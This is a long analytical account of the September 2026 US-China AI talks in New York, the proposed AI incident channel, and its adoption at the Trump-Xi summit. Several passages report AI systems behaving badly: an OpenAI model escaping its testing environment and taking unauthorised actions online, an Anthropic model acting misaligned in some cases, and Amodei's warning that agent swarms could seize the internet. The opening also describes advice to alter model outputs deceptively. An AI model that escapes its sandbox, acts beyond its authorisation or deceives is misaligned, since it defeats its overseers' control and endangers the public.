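The dispute also made the American proposal on cyberattacks harder to carry out. The agencies advised American companies that suspected distillation to subtly alter their models' answers to make the data less useful. Companies that followed this advice would have been deceiving some of the Chinese developers they were supposed to share warnings with under the proposal.

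### The company heads and the slowdown

Several leaders of American AI companies wanted the governments to go further. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked companies to slow the rate at which they improved their models, so that safety measures could catch up. Without an agreement to slow down, he warned, AI agents acting as a swarm might be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said they agreed with him. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had already written that international coordination on AI development "needs to become a top priority for governments", in a passage quoted by Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*. (Sloan, who welcomed the emerging consensus, thought this part would be a challenge.)

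Amodei wrote that slowing down globally "will require cooperation with China". In the same essay he asked the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. His company, Anthropic, had argued similarly in May in *2028* (2026), which called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

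These positions are compatible, since a country with a long lead can slow down and stay ahead, while one that is barely ahead risks losing its place. But they make a poor offer to China, because Chinese companies would have to slow down while they were behind and still short of chips. This makes Guo's complaint about confrontation easier to understand, whatever he thought of the risks. The state-run Global Times also dismissed the essay.

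Trump and China's Foreign Ministry both rejected Amodei's proposal. Trump feared that a slowdown would help China catch up, while Chinese officials objected to a plan designed to keep China behind.

### The case for and against talking

Some former American officials thought talks would be worthwhile even without an agreement. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu told an audience in San Francisco in July that talking to Chinese officials is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going", by which she meant China's methods, successes and failures. She added that if the United States shut itself out, it would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

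Her argument should appeal to people who distrust China because it does not depend on Chinese goodwill. However, it depends on whom China sends, since generalist diplomats with prepared statements would reveal little about Chinese laboratories. Chinese officials have a reason to send such diplomats if they expect Americans to look for weaknesses. Chinese officials would also learn about American AI, and they probably had more to learn than the Americans did when the subject was Mythos.

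Opponents can object that talks reward a rival. The US government had just accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and holding a high-level meeting twelve days later would mean treating China as a responsible partner without requiring it to change anything. Trump's reasoning about a slowdown raises a related worry that any limit agreed in such talks would hurt the leader more than the follower. This is a much better argument against limits than against talks, because discussing hackers does not slow down an American company. The US government can also threaten sanctions while it talks, as it did in July.

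Verification is the more serious difficulty. It is harder than counting missiles, because inspectors outside a data centre cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a dangerous new model or serving customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a coordinated slowdown as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic concedes that a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced laboratories in several countries.

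One way around this is to limit data centres instead, since large ones are hard to hide. Before Xi's visit, Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposed that the two countries cap the number of gigawatts of new data centres they build. The post expects the next step in the race to be AI systems that improve themselves, and argues that these will need so much additional capacity that even a crude cap would delay them significantly. However, a cap would not stop companies from getting more out of the chips they already have, and it would preserve the advantage of whichever country started with more capacity. Neither government publicly took up the idea.

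Verification matters less when governments only exchange information. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. One government could still send a late or misleading alert, but the other would have given up little by listening. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, also thought such a system was achievable, but did not expect it to reduce competition. He said companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage and the security concerns would remain.

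### Where the agendas overlapped

Neither government asked for a slowdown, the company heads' main demand. Both wanted to discuss frontier models and open-weight models. Bessent wanted models to meet the same standards, which could have meant new requirements for Chinese developers. But Chinese officials wanted to know whether the United States would restrict their open-weight models, and presumably hoped it would not.

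George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" view of the competition as the main problem. He still saw room for cooperation on some issues of common interest, and thought the governments could leave distillation and the use of AI in weapons for later meetings. Bessent used similar language after the talks, telling reporters he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Sedensky.

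The clearest common threat was AI-assisted hacking. Bessent had worried about it since Mythos appeared, and Chinese officials had put the same model on their list. A criminal group could attack a bank in either country with a model from the other. The American idea of sharing information about such attacks was fairly close to the technical exchange Chinese officials had reportedly asked for.

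## The talks in New York on 20 September 2026

### The day and the delegations

The talks were due to start at about 10:30 on Sunday morning, according to *US Treasury’s Bessent, China’s He to launch talks on AI, trade* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026). JPMorgan Chase had lent the two governments space in its Manhattan headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close off much of midtown. Stanciuc reports that the bank took no part. On his way in, Bessent told reporters he was looking forward to "focused, fulsome and constructive talks" ahead of the leaders' meeting on Thursday (*US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). The talks lasted about eight hours, according to an AFP report published by eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).

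Press reports name only four participants. Bessent and Greer represented the United States. He Lifeng led the Chinese team, which included Li Chenggang, a trade negotiator whom Beijing had recently promoted to the top-level post of international trade representative. Bessent and He Lifeng also spoke one-on-one that day, a source told AFP.

All four men work on trade or economic policy. No report identifies an AI specialist or technical official on either side, and neither government appears to have published a list of its delegation. Some may still have attended, since ministers bring staff whom reporters do not name. Reuters suggested on 4 September that two science officials, Michael Kratsios and Yin Hejun, might attend, but reporters would probably have mentioned either man if he had come. The public record of attendance is less detailed than for the 2024 Geneva talks, when it at least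 showed which agencies had sent people.

He Lifeng also brought a group of Chinese companies to the United States to take part in economic and trade consultations before the summit. Lawder and Slodkowski compare the group to the American chief executives who went to Beijing with Trump in May. They do not name the companies, and none is reported to have joined the discussion of AI.

It is unclear whether lower-ranking officials continued the talks the next day, Monday. Axios had reported beforehand that they might, and a source told AFP the same. Stanciuc wrote that working-level teams continued into Monday, but her article appeared before 6 a.m. New York time that day, so she was probably describing a plan. The Chinese accounts of the talks mention no Monday session. He Lifeng was due to stay in the United States until the 23rd, so there was time for one.

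### What Bessent told reporters

Late on Sunday, Bessent and Greer spoke to reporters in the bank's lobby. AFP says the Chinese delegation did not address the press, but Stanciuc quotes Li, who may have been speaking in passing, as calling the talks "not bad" and confirming that they had covered AI. So for the first few hours, almost everything the public knew about the AI discussion came from Bessent.

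He said the United States had proposed "a notification mechanism between the two countries" for AI incidents. He defined an incident loosely, as a situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI". Lim and Kok note that he did not explain how the mechanism would work. Stanciuc writes that he presented it as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty.

Bessent's reasons were general. He wanted the two countries to share a view of their "common goals and common threats" and thought it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, Sedensky reported. He compared this to "any cross-border activity". As Treasury head, he may have been thinking of finance, where regulators in rival countries routinely warn each other about troubled banks. The comparison makes the proposal sound ordinary, which probably helped with an American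 audience suspicious of any deal with China.

On Sunday evening, Bessent described alerts between governments and did not mention AI companies, although earlier press reports had suggested they would have a role. The Reuters story had included the idea of self-policing. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei had reported that the Americans would raise the misuse of AI agents and ask laboratories on both sides to exchange information about threats.

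Alerts between governments would spare American developers the awkwardness of warning Chinese competitors directly. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and a company is likely to be the first to notice when its own model has done something dangerous. The negotiators may have dropped the idea of involving companies, or discussed it without Bessent saying so.

### What the two sides had agreed

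Reports of Bessent's remarks differ on whether the two sides had already set up a formal dialogue on AI. Mueller wrote that officials had "discussed standing up" one, and AFP also reported that they had discussed it. Lim and Kok reported that, according to Bessent, the dialogue "has been established" and might next meet in two months. Reuters, in its first story after the talks, said only that the two sides had agreed to meet again.

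These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials had just held one meeting on AI and agreed to hold another, so Bessent could fairly call that an established dialogue even if nobody had settled its form. The date he suggested, two months after 20 September, was about when Trump and Xi expected to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen. He may have meant to hold the next AI talks alongside a leaders' meeting as well.

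A short post on the website Investment Watch Blog, *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026), cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo. It links to a Kyodo article but quotes neither Bessent nor Kyodo in support of its headline. AP and AFP, which covered Bessent's remarks that evening, do not mention a written framework.

The claim therefore remains unconfirmed. "On paper" could be a loose version of "has been established", or it could mean that a draft text existed. A draft is plausible because the two governments published nearly matching announcements five and six days later, but officials could have written those after Sunday.

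The table shows where each subject stood on the evening of 20 September.

| Subject | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI notification mechanism | US proposal, with no public Chinese reply | Sedensky; Stanciuc |
| Another meeting on AI | Agreed, without a date, place or format | Stanciuc |
| Formal AI dialogue | Discussed, or already established, depending on the report | Mueller; Lim and Kok |
| Board of Trade | Agreed to put into operation | Sedensky |
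| Goods for lower tariffs | Still under discussion | Sedensky; eNCA |
| Rare earths and the tariff truce | On the agenda, with no result announced | Lawder and Slodkowski |

In written comments to AP, George Chen of The Asia Group called the notification mechanism the "initial outcome" of the talks, although it was still only an American proposal. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) records that it became an agreement when Trump and Xi accepted it at the White House later that week.

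### The Chinese accounts

Xinhua, China's official news agency, published its readout on Monday. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and uses the usual phrases about mutual respect and "win-win cooperation". Its last sentence reads, "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The readout does not mention the American proposal, incidents or a further meeting on AI. China Daily nevertheless ran the story under a headline about AI, so its editors evidently considered the AI talks the main news.

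The Commerce Ministry gave slightly more detail on 24 September, when its spokesperson, He Yadong, told a press conference that the two governments had held "their first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

He Yadong first listed the trade subjects and said that the two sides had "reached multiple points of consensus" on them. He then mentioned the AI dialogue separately and did not claim any consensus on it. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published his remarks late on Thursday afternoon in Beijing, which was early morning in Washington. Hours before Trump and Xi met, China had still not publicly answered the American proposal.

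Chinese officials most likely stayed silent because they were leaving the announcement to Xi. Reuters' sources had said earlier in the month that Beijing saw the AI talks as a major result for the summit. If a vice premier had announced that result on Sunday, it would no longer have been news at the summit. The officials may instead have been undecided or disliked the idea, but the speed of the leaders' agreement suggests that China was not seriously reluctant.

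The Chinese readout of the 2024 Geneva talks included a stern protest against American restrictions on AI. Neither Xinhua nor the Commerce Ministry reported such a protest this time. The omission may reflect a better meeting, or only courtesy in the week of a state visit.

### How much of the day was trade

No official has said how the eight hours were divided. Before the meeting, a person familiar with the planning put AI security ahead of trade, according to AsiaOne's *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He to meet on Sunday at JPMorgan headquarters* (2026), while Lawder and Slodkowski listed the tariff truce first, then rare earths, then AI. Afterwards, The News International's *US-China AI talks* (2026) said AI safety proposals had taken "center stage".

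That description fits the press coverage better than the meeting itself, where trade probably took up most of the time. The notification mechanism led the headlines because it was the newest thing Bessent had to announce. But the officials also had a long list of trade business, most of it left over from the May summit, and all four named participants were there because they handle trade. In Geneva in 2024, the two governments spent seven hours on AI alone, so even if AI took half of the Sunday in New York, it got much less time than it had there.

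The most urgent trade issue was the truce that Trump and Xi had reached in Busan, South Korea, in late 2025, which was due to expire on 10 November 2026. It capped the American tariffs on Chinese goods from Trump's second term at about 20%, after each country had raised its tariffs on the other above 100%. China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths was due to expire on the same day.

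Since Busan, the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under a national emergencies law. The negotiators therefore had to discuss extending a truce while his administration was replacing those tariffs under other laws. The administration had restored a 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods over allegations of forced labour and was finishing an investigation into excess industrial capacity that could lead to more tariffs.

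Rare earths were the main American complaint. China had promised under the truce to restore the flow of these and other critical minerals. Two days before the talks, a senior US official told reporters that China's performance "has not been up to par". Bessent and Greer did not announce any progress on the issue on Sunday. The Americans were also waiting for China to keep its May promises to buy an additional $17 billion of farm goods a year and more than 200 Boeing aircraft. AFP also cited Iran as a source of friction, because the United States was at war with Iran and China bought much of Iran's oil.

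The Board of Trade, the tariff body from the May summit, was the clearest result of the day. *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026) reported plans to "operationalize" it. Greer told reporters that the leaders' ideas from May "have become reality", and that China's list could include consumer goods and the American list could include energy, farm products and medical devices.

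Neither government had cut any tariffs yet. Greer said that teams were still working on which goods to include, and neither side published product lists or rates. He Yadong used a different name for the new body, "trade council", and also mentioned an investment council. He listed as another subject the extension of "the Kuala Lumpur joint arrangement", which appears to be China's name for the terms of the truce. The trade talks had gone a step further than the AI talks because both governments publicly confirmed the new body, but its work also still lay ahead.

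### Chip export controls

According to Stanciuc, Greer said the United States kept export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them out of the AI discussion. She is the only one to report the remark, which does not appear in the AP and AFP stories from that evening.

It is consistent with what Greer had said before. After the Beijing summit in May, he told Bloomberg TV, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). He added that it was up to China whether its companies bought Nvidia's H200 chips. By that account, Washington was prepared to change what it sold to China unilaterally, but not to negotiate over it.

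The Chinese accounts neither confirm nor contradict Greer. In July, He Lifeng had expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, so he may well have complained about chips on Sunday, perhaps when he and Bessent were alone. He could have raised the subject even if the Americans refused to negotiate over it.

Keeping chips out made the AI discussion easier to finish than the one in Geneva. The Chinese side agreed to meet again on AI without any public concession on chips. That suggests Beijing wanted an AI result for its own reasons, whether to reduce the risk of AI-assisted attacks or to give Xi something to announce. It is less clear how long the arrangement could last. If later talks moved from alerts to limits on what Chinese companies could release, Chinese officials would have a good reason to bring up the chips those companies could not buy.

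### How analysts judged the meeting

George Chen gave the most favourable assessment. He told Lim and Kok that the meeting was a success because both sides had committed to further talks, and that he did not expect one meeting to solve everything. He also told AP that other countries might follow the precedent of an alert system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought that if the two countries put the proposal into effect, it could become the first mechanism between them made specifically for AI crises.

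The two men disagree slightly about trust. Chen said that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built", while Sun thinks an alert system can work without it. Their views are compatible if Chen meant the harder subjects that he would leave for later.

The sceptics mostly did not object to the proposal. Manoj Harjani, the researcher in Singapore, thought it achievable but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively. Lim and Kok pointed out that earlier direct lines between the two countries had not always worked. In 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Lim and Kok also thought private companies were missing from the plan.

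Other doubts concerned the upcoming presidential summit. Anna Ashton, a trade analyst, told Reuters before the talks that she expected "some show of deliverables" because of the summit, but no breakthrough. She thought both sides would be content with the status quo. Her prediction covered the whole agenda, but it also applies to AI. An announcement on AI is weak evidence of how much the two governments care about the issue when they need something to announce by Thursday.

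Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, also had low expectations of the summit and hoped mainly that the truce would hold until the end of the year. He chairs The Asia Group, where George Chen, who gave the most favorable assessment of the New York talks, is a partner. Their views are compatible because Campbell was talking about the relationship as a whole, and the two countries could easily reach a new agreement on AI alerts without otherwise improving relations.

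### AI safety inside a trade negotiation

The trade channel's main advantage was that it already worked, whereas the Geneva dialogue had never reached a second round. Tariffs expire on fixed dates and trade officials have to meet before then, so AI talks attached to their meetings would be much harder to neglect.

The talks also gave the proposal a quick route to the two leaders. Bessent described it on Sunday, four days before Trump and Xi met. A group of technical officials would probably have written a better proposal, but they might have needed months to get it to either president. The leaders were likely to meet again at APEC in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and each meeting would give the negotiators another deadline.

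However, negotiators who need a result in four days will choose one that is quick to explain and requires little of either country, such as a notification mechanism. That may still be worth having, but AI specialists might have preferred to begin with common tests for dangerous abilities, for example, which take longer to agree on and are less interesting to announce.

A related problem is that nobody known to have been in the room on 20 September works on assessing AI incidents. If an AI system attacked a power grid, the officials handling the alert would need to judge quickly what the system was, who controlled it and whether it could spread. Such expertise mattered little while the only question was whether to have alerts at all, but it would matter more once officials had to decide which incidents deserve one.

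Using the trade channel also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The truce had seven weeks left to run, and both governments had threatened new measures over the summer. If the truce had collapsed, the next round of trade talks might have been cancelled, and the AI talks with it. That would be especially bad for alerts, since a warning matters most when the two governments are on bad terms and each is inclined to suspect the other of an attack. An alert line could avoid this if it ran between other officials and stayed open regardless of the trade talks.

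Excluding export controls ruled out a "chips for safety" bargain, but tariffs, rare earths and aircraft orders were still open to negotiation in the same building that day. China could have withheld its answer on AI alerts until it heard what Washington would do about the truce. There are no reports that it did, and trying would have weakened China's position, because Chinese officials reportedly also wanted an AI result for the summit.

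For a first meeting, the advantages probably outweighed these problems, because the trade negotiators were the people most likely to hold a second one. The problems matter more once the subject becomes more technical. MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to send senior officials and experts together would then be easy to follow within the trade channel. Bessent and He Lifeng could set the agenda and leave the discussion to people who test models. On 24 September, He Yadong promised "close communication" on follow-up work under the trade mechanism, but did not say whether that work included AI or which ministry would do it.

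## Xi's state visit and the AI agreement

### The visit, 23–25 September

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, before Xi arrived, Trump compared worries about AI safety to climate change and other supposed "hoaxes" and promised to "encourage [AI], not rein it in", according to *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026). He also said US government documents would call the technology "super intelligence".

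Xi's visit began the next day with a red-carpet welcome at Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington. Meanwhile, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI in New York. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the council that, if managed poorly, "AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

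On the morning of Thursday 24 September, before his meetings with Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic that day but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Prescott places the post after the meetings, but Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026), a Reuters story, was online by about 8:30 a.m. in Washington and describes them as still to come. The post is therefore Trump's prediction of Xi's position and not evidence of anything Xi told him.

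Leaving AI "exactly where it is" meant keeping light American rules. Under an executive order Trump signed in June, the government asks developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The Justice Department can prosecute companies under existing law. The administration went further once, putting export controls on Anthropic's Fable model in the summer, but it soon lifted them.

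In his opening remarks that day, Xi said "we have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep its development "always under human control". Trump told guests in the Grand Foyer of the White House that he and Xi would discuss security, technology and AI, and that they could achieve much by focusing on common interests. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed the warnings from Silicon Valley, and described Xi as showing some openness to setting boundaries.

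Xi's one sentence about "human control" may be too little to support a strong conclusion. He did not name a boundary, and almost any government could accept the phrase. The Lima statement of 2024 applied it to one specific decision, the use of nuclear weapons, whereas Xi applied it to all AI without saying who should control what. His tone still differed from Trump's. Xi publicly accepted that governments have a responsibility to manage AI, two days after Trump told the UN that he would not rein it in.

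China's readout of the talks was more practical. Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In Geneva in 2024, the US had complained about China's misuse of AI. Xi now presented misuse as a problem for both countries, as Bessent had done after the New York talks.

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) lists Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the guests at the state dinner that evening. Musk sat at the main table with the two presidents. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman and Musk had both endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but there are no reports that anyone negotiated about AI at the dinner.

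On Friday the presidents had tea at the White House, and Trump took Xi to the National Archives to see the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution. Trump wrote on Truth Social that the talks had been "very productive" and that "tremendous things will be happening", without saying what they were. On AI, he gave only one detail, that Xi "seemed to like" the name super intelligence.

### Why the first reports found no AI result

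Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), published during that last day, reported "no major breakthroughs" on trade or AI safety. This was a fair account of what the public knew, since the presidents had not issued a joint statement and neither government had yet published a list of results. Bessent had already announced the main AI ideas on Sunday, which left little new to report.

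Greer told Al Jazeera that governments have no department of AI, so it can be unclear whom to call when something goes wrong. He compared the solution to the Cold War link between the Kremlin and the White House. He also said that officials from both countries planned to meet again on AI within the next month.

He also told American reporters that the talks did not cover sales of advanced chips, which he called the "crown jewels of American technology". This supports Stanciuc's report that the United States had kept chip controls out of Sunday's AI discussion.

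Another remark attributed to Greer is unconfirmed. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), a story on the website Auton AI News, quotes him as confirming that there were "no specific new AI developments" from the summit. Al Jazeera's account of his comments that day does not include the phrase, and no news agency or major newspaper is known to have carried it. Greer may well have said it, and it would have been roughly true on Friday afternoon if he meant that nothing had changed since New York.

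Mills's story was also out of date when it appeared. The website posted it at about 5 a.m. on Saturday, Washington time, more than five hours after the White House published its results. Mills wrote that the two sides had agreed only to continue a dialogue and to discuss an incident-notification mechanism, but the White House had already announced an agreement to establish an incident channel.

### The two announcements

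The White House published the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) at 11:29 p.m. on Friday 25 September, after Xi's programme in Washington had ended. The White House uses fact sheets to list what it considers the results of a meeting. Beijing did not comment at first, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

China confirmed the agreement about six hours later. At 5:24 p.m. on Saturday in Beijing, Xinhua, the state news agency, issued an urgent bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). That evening, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gave the full official list, with AI as the seventh item. This was the first time China had publicly accepted the American idea of a link for AI incidents, which Bessent had described six days earlier.

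The table compares the AI passages, using the American wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
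| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Agreement on the name | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two governments almost certainly negotiated the wording, since both accounts use the phrases "exchange views on risks and benefits" and "bilateral communication channel". Their accounts of the Geneva talks had overlapped only in general terms. This time they seem to have agreed on three sentences and then each changed a few words.

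The American wording is "by November", while the Chinese is "in November". "By November" could mean before 1 November or no later than the end of the month. Greer's remark about a meeting within the next month pointed to October, while Bessent's mention on Sunday of a two-month interval pointed to late November. The American wording can cover both, but the Chinese wording allows only November, when Xi was to host Trump and other leaders at the APEC forum in Shenzhen. ABC News reported the White House's date as "in November", so at least some American readers saw no difference.

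A meeting in late October would therefore have complied with the American text but not the Chinese one. Neither government specified the date, the location or who would lead its delegation.

Neither government defined an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out on Saturday that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Neither AI passage includes Xi's phrase about human control or mentions export controls, distillation, open-weight models or any limit on development. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough that some of these subjects could still come up.

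Outside AI, the two governments publicized different results. The White House announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also covered rare earths, a Board of Investment and North Korea. The Chinese list does not mention coal, rare earths or North Korea, and it refers to the Board of Trade "and other mechanisms" without naming the Board of Investment.

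The Chinese government gave more space to the relationship itself. The first item on its list was an agreement to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and in another it recalled that the two countries were allies in the Second World War. It also reported joint drug investigations and a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

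The two governments sometimes worded the same result differently to suit themselves. The White House said the leaders agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while in the Chinese version, Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The AI passages are closer, apart from the name.

### The name "super intelligence"

According to the White House, the two sides agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI". China has not confirmed this. Its official list and Xinhua's bulletins use "AI" throughout, including in the name of the Dialogue.

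The evidence that Xi agreed is thin. On Friday, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name and that "everyone last night agreed, also", referring to the state dinner. That sounds like pleasant dinner conversation that the White House then listed as a result. Xi may have said that Americans could use whatever name they liked, or he may have agreed to more and his officials may have decided not to write it down. Chinese officials continued to use the old term the next day.

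The White House uses the new name as a plain substitute for AI, so the Dialogue has the same subject in both texts. But researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Someone who took "SI incidents" in that sense would conclude that the channel was for emergencies with machines that may not exist yet, and that a criminal gang using an ordinary chatbot to attack a bank did not qualify. Bessent was clearly referring to present-day systems on 20 September, and the Chinese wording rules out the narrow reading for China. The two texts together would support the broad reading if officials ever had to settle the point.

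The name "superintelligence" could cause more trouble inside the United States. American lawmakers had proposed a ban on superintelligence that same week, according to Al Jazeera, presumably meaning the hypothetical kind. If government documents used the same word for every AI product, such a law would be harder to write and easier to ridicule. Trump wanted the change because he considers "artificial intelligence" a poor and inaccurate name.

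The disagreement is also a reason to read the White House fact sheet with care, since it reports a shared decision that the Chinese government's account does not support. The evidence for the Dialogue and the incident channel is stronger because both governments announced them in nearly the same words.

### What the summit took from New York

On 20 September, Bessent had already mentioned a version of every AI item in the two announcements. He proposed a notification mechanism, described a dialogue as already established and said he expected another meeting. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on the channel during the New York talks.

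The leaders' main addition was China's consent. They also gave the Dialogue an official name, a purpose and a month for its next meeting. In May, Xinhua had reported only that the leaders agreed to "hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, without mentioning a date or incidents.

The proposal had changed by the time it reached the White House. The final texts describe a channel for communicating about AI incidents but do not mention national security or notification, both of which Bessent had mentioned. The new wording is broader in that it could cover smaller incidents, but it commits the governments to less, since a government can have a channel without promising to use it. The change may have been needed to get China's agreement, or the drafters may have just wanted a short sentence. Neither government has explained it.

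The word "benefits" was also new, as Bessent had talked mostly about threats on Sunday. It may have come from the Chinese side, since China's Foreign Ministry had said in May that the two countries should promote AI development as well as improve its governance. But Trump disliked talk of AI risks, so he had a reason to want it too.

The phrase "next exchange" implies that both governments counted the New York talks as the first. Chinese usage is consistent with this, since Xinhua had already used the word "dialogues" on 21 September, Xi spoke of continuing a dialogue on the 24th, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) referred to a "next round". The Dialogue therefore held its first meeting several days before the two governments announced its creation. By this count, the November meeting would be the second, which the Geneva talks never had.

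It is less clear that the Dialogue still belonged to the trade channel. In the Chinese list, the leaders endorse the results of the trade consultations in item five, which covers only tariffs and trade bodies. AI appears in item seven, which does not mention the trade teams. China's Commerce Ministry had separated the two in the same way on 24 September. Beijing may have wanted to be free to hand AI to other officials later, or the list may simply have been sorted by subject.

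On trade, the leaders endorsed what their negotiators had prepared. The Board of Trade began operating that week, according to the White House, and the two countries agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. They also extended the truce that was due to expire on 10 November, without giving a new expiry date. The truce appears in the Chinese list as the outcomes of the Kuala Lumpur consultations. ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) explains that it suspends both China's rare-earth controls and the American Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted ones. The extension made a trade dispute less likely to disrupt the next AI meeting.

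### What Trump said afterwards

Trump played down the AI result within days. At an event in Washington on Tuesday 29 September, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He repeated his 13 September statement that he wanted to keep the American lead, and added that the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways".

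According to a Thai-language report on the news site RYT9 (2026), he also said that he and Xi had talked about AI safety at the summit, but not much, because he did not want to do anything about it. If the presidents hardly discussed the subject, their officials must have settled the AI passages, either in New York or in the days that followed.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, put the same position more diplomatically. He said that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The US government had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. China, by contrast, has long wanted a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations.

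Trump's remarks do not strictly contradict the agreement. The two governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel, neither of which requires him to govern anything jointly with Xi. But American officials could infer from the remarks how little they could offer at the next meeting, and Chinese officials could infer that Trump cared more about his country's lead than about a common approach.

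In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, about 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump met Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and other technology executives at the White House on the same Tuesday. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the aim was to balance innovation and oversight, but warned that heavy regulation would mean losing the race to China.

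### How analysts judged the AI result

Prescott, who writes on American foreign policy for the Carnegie Endowment, was the harshest critic. He contrasted the ceremonies with what AI companies disclosed that week. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its testing environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic reported that its newest model showed "misaligned behavior", meaning it acted against its developers' intentions, at least 1.5% of the time. The presidents hosted the heads of these companies at dinner. Prescott argues that people will remember the summit as "a fatal blunder" if a worse incident happens before governments act.

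Prescott thought that some understanding between the two countries, short of a treaty, could reduce the danger, even if each put its own safeguards in place in parallel. This is a modest demand, and neither president announced any new safeguard, so his criticism is hard to dismiss. He is less convincing when he writes that the leaders' meeting produced no apparent progress beyond what Trump's team had announced beforehand. China's public acceptance of the channel was progress, and the Chinese government had published it four days before his article appeared.

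*Triumph or Procrastination?* (2026), a collection of short comments by Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues on the website War on the Rocks, is also mostly critical on this point. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute called the whole summit "pageantry and procrastination" and thought the lack of room for substance was deliberate. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, saw little progress on AI. He expected the incident mechanism to be of little use because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during crises.

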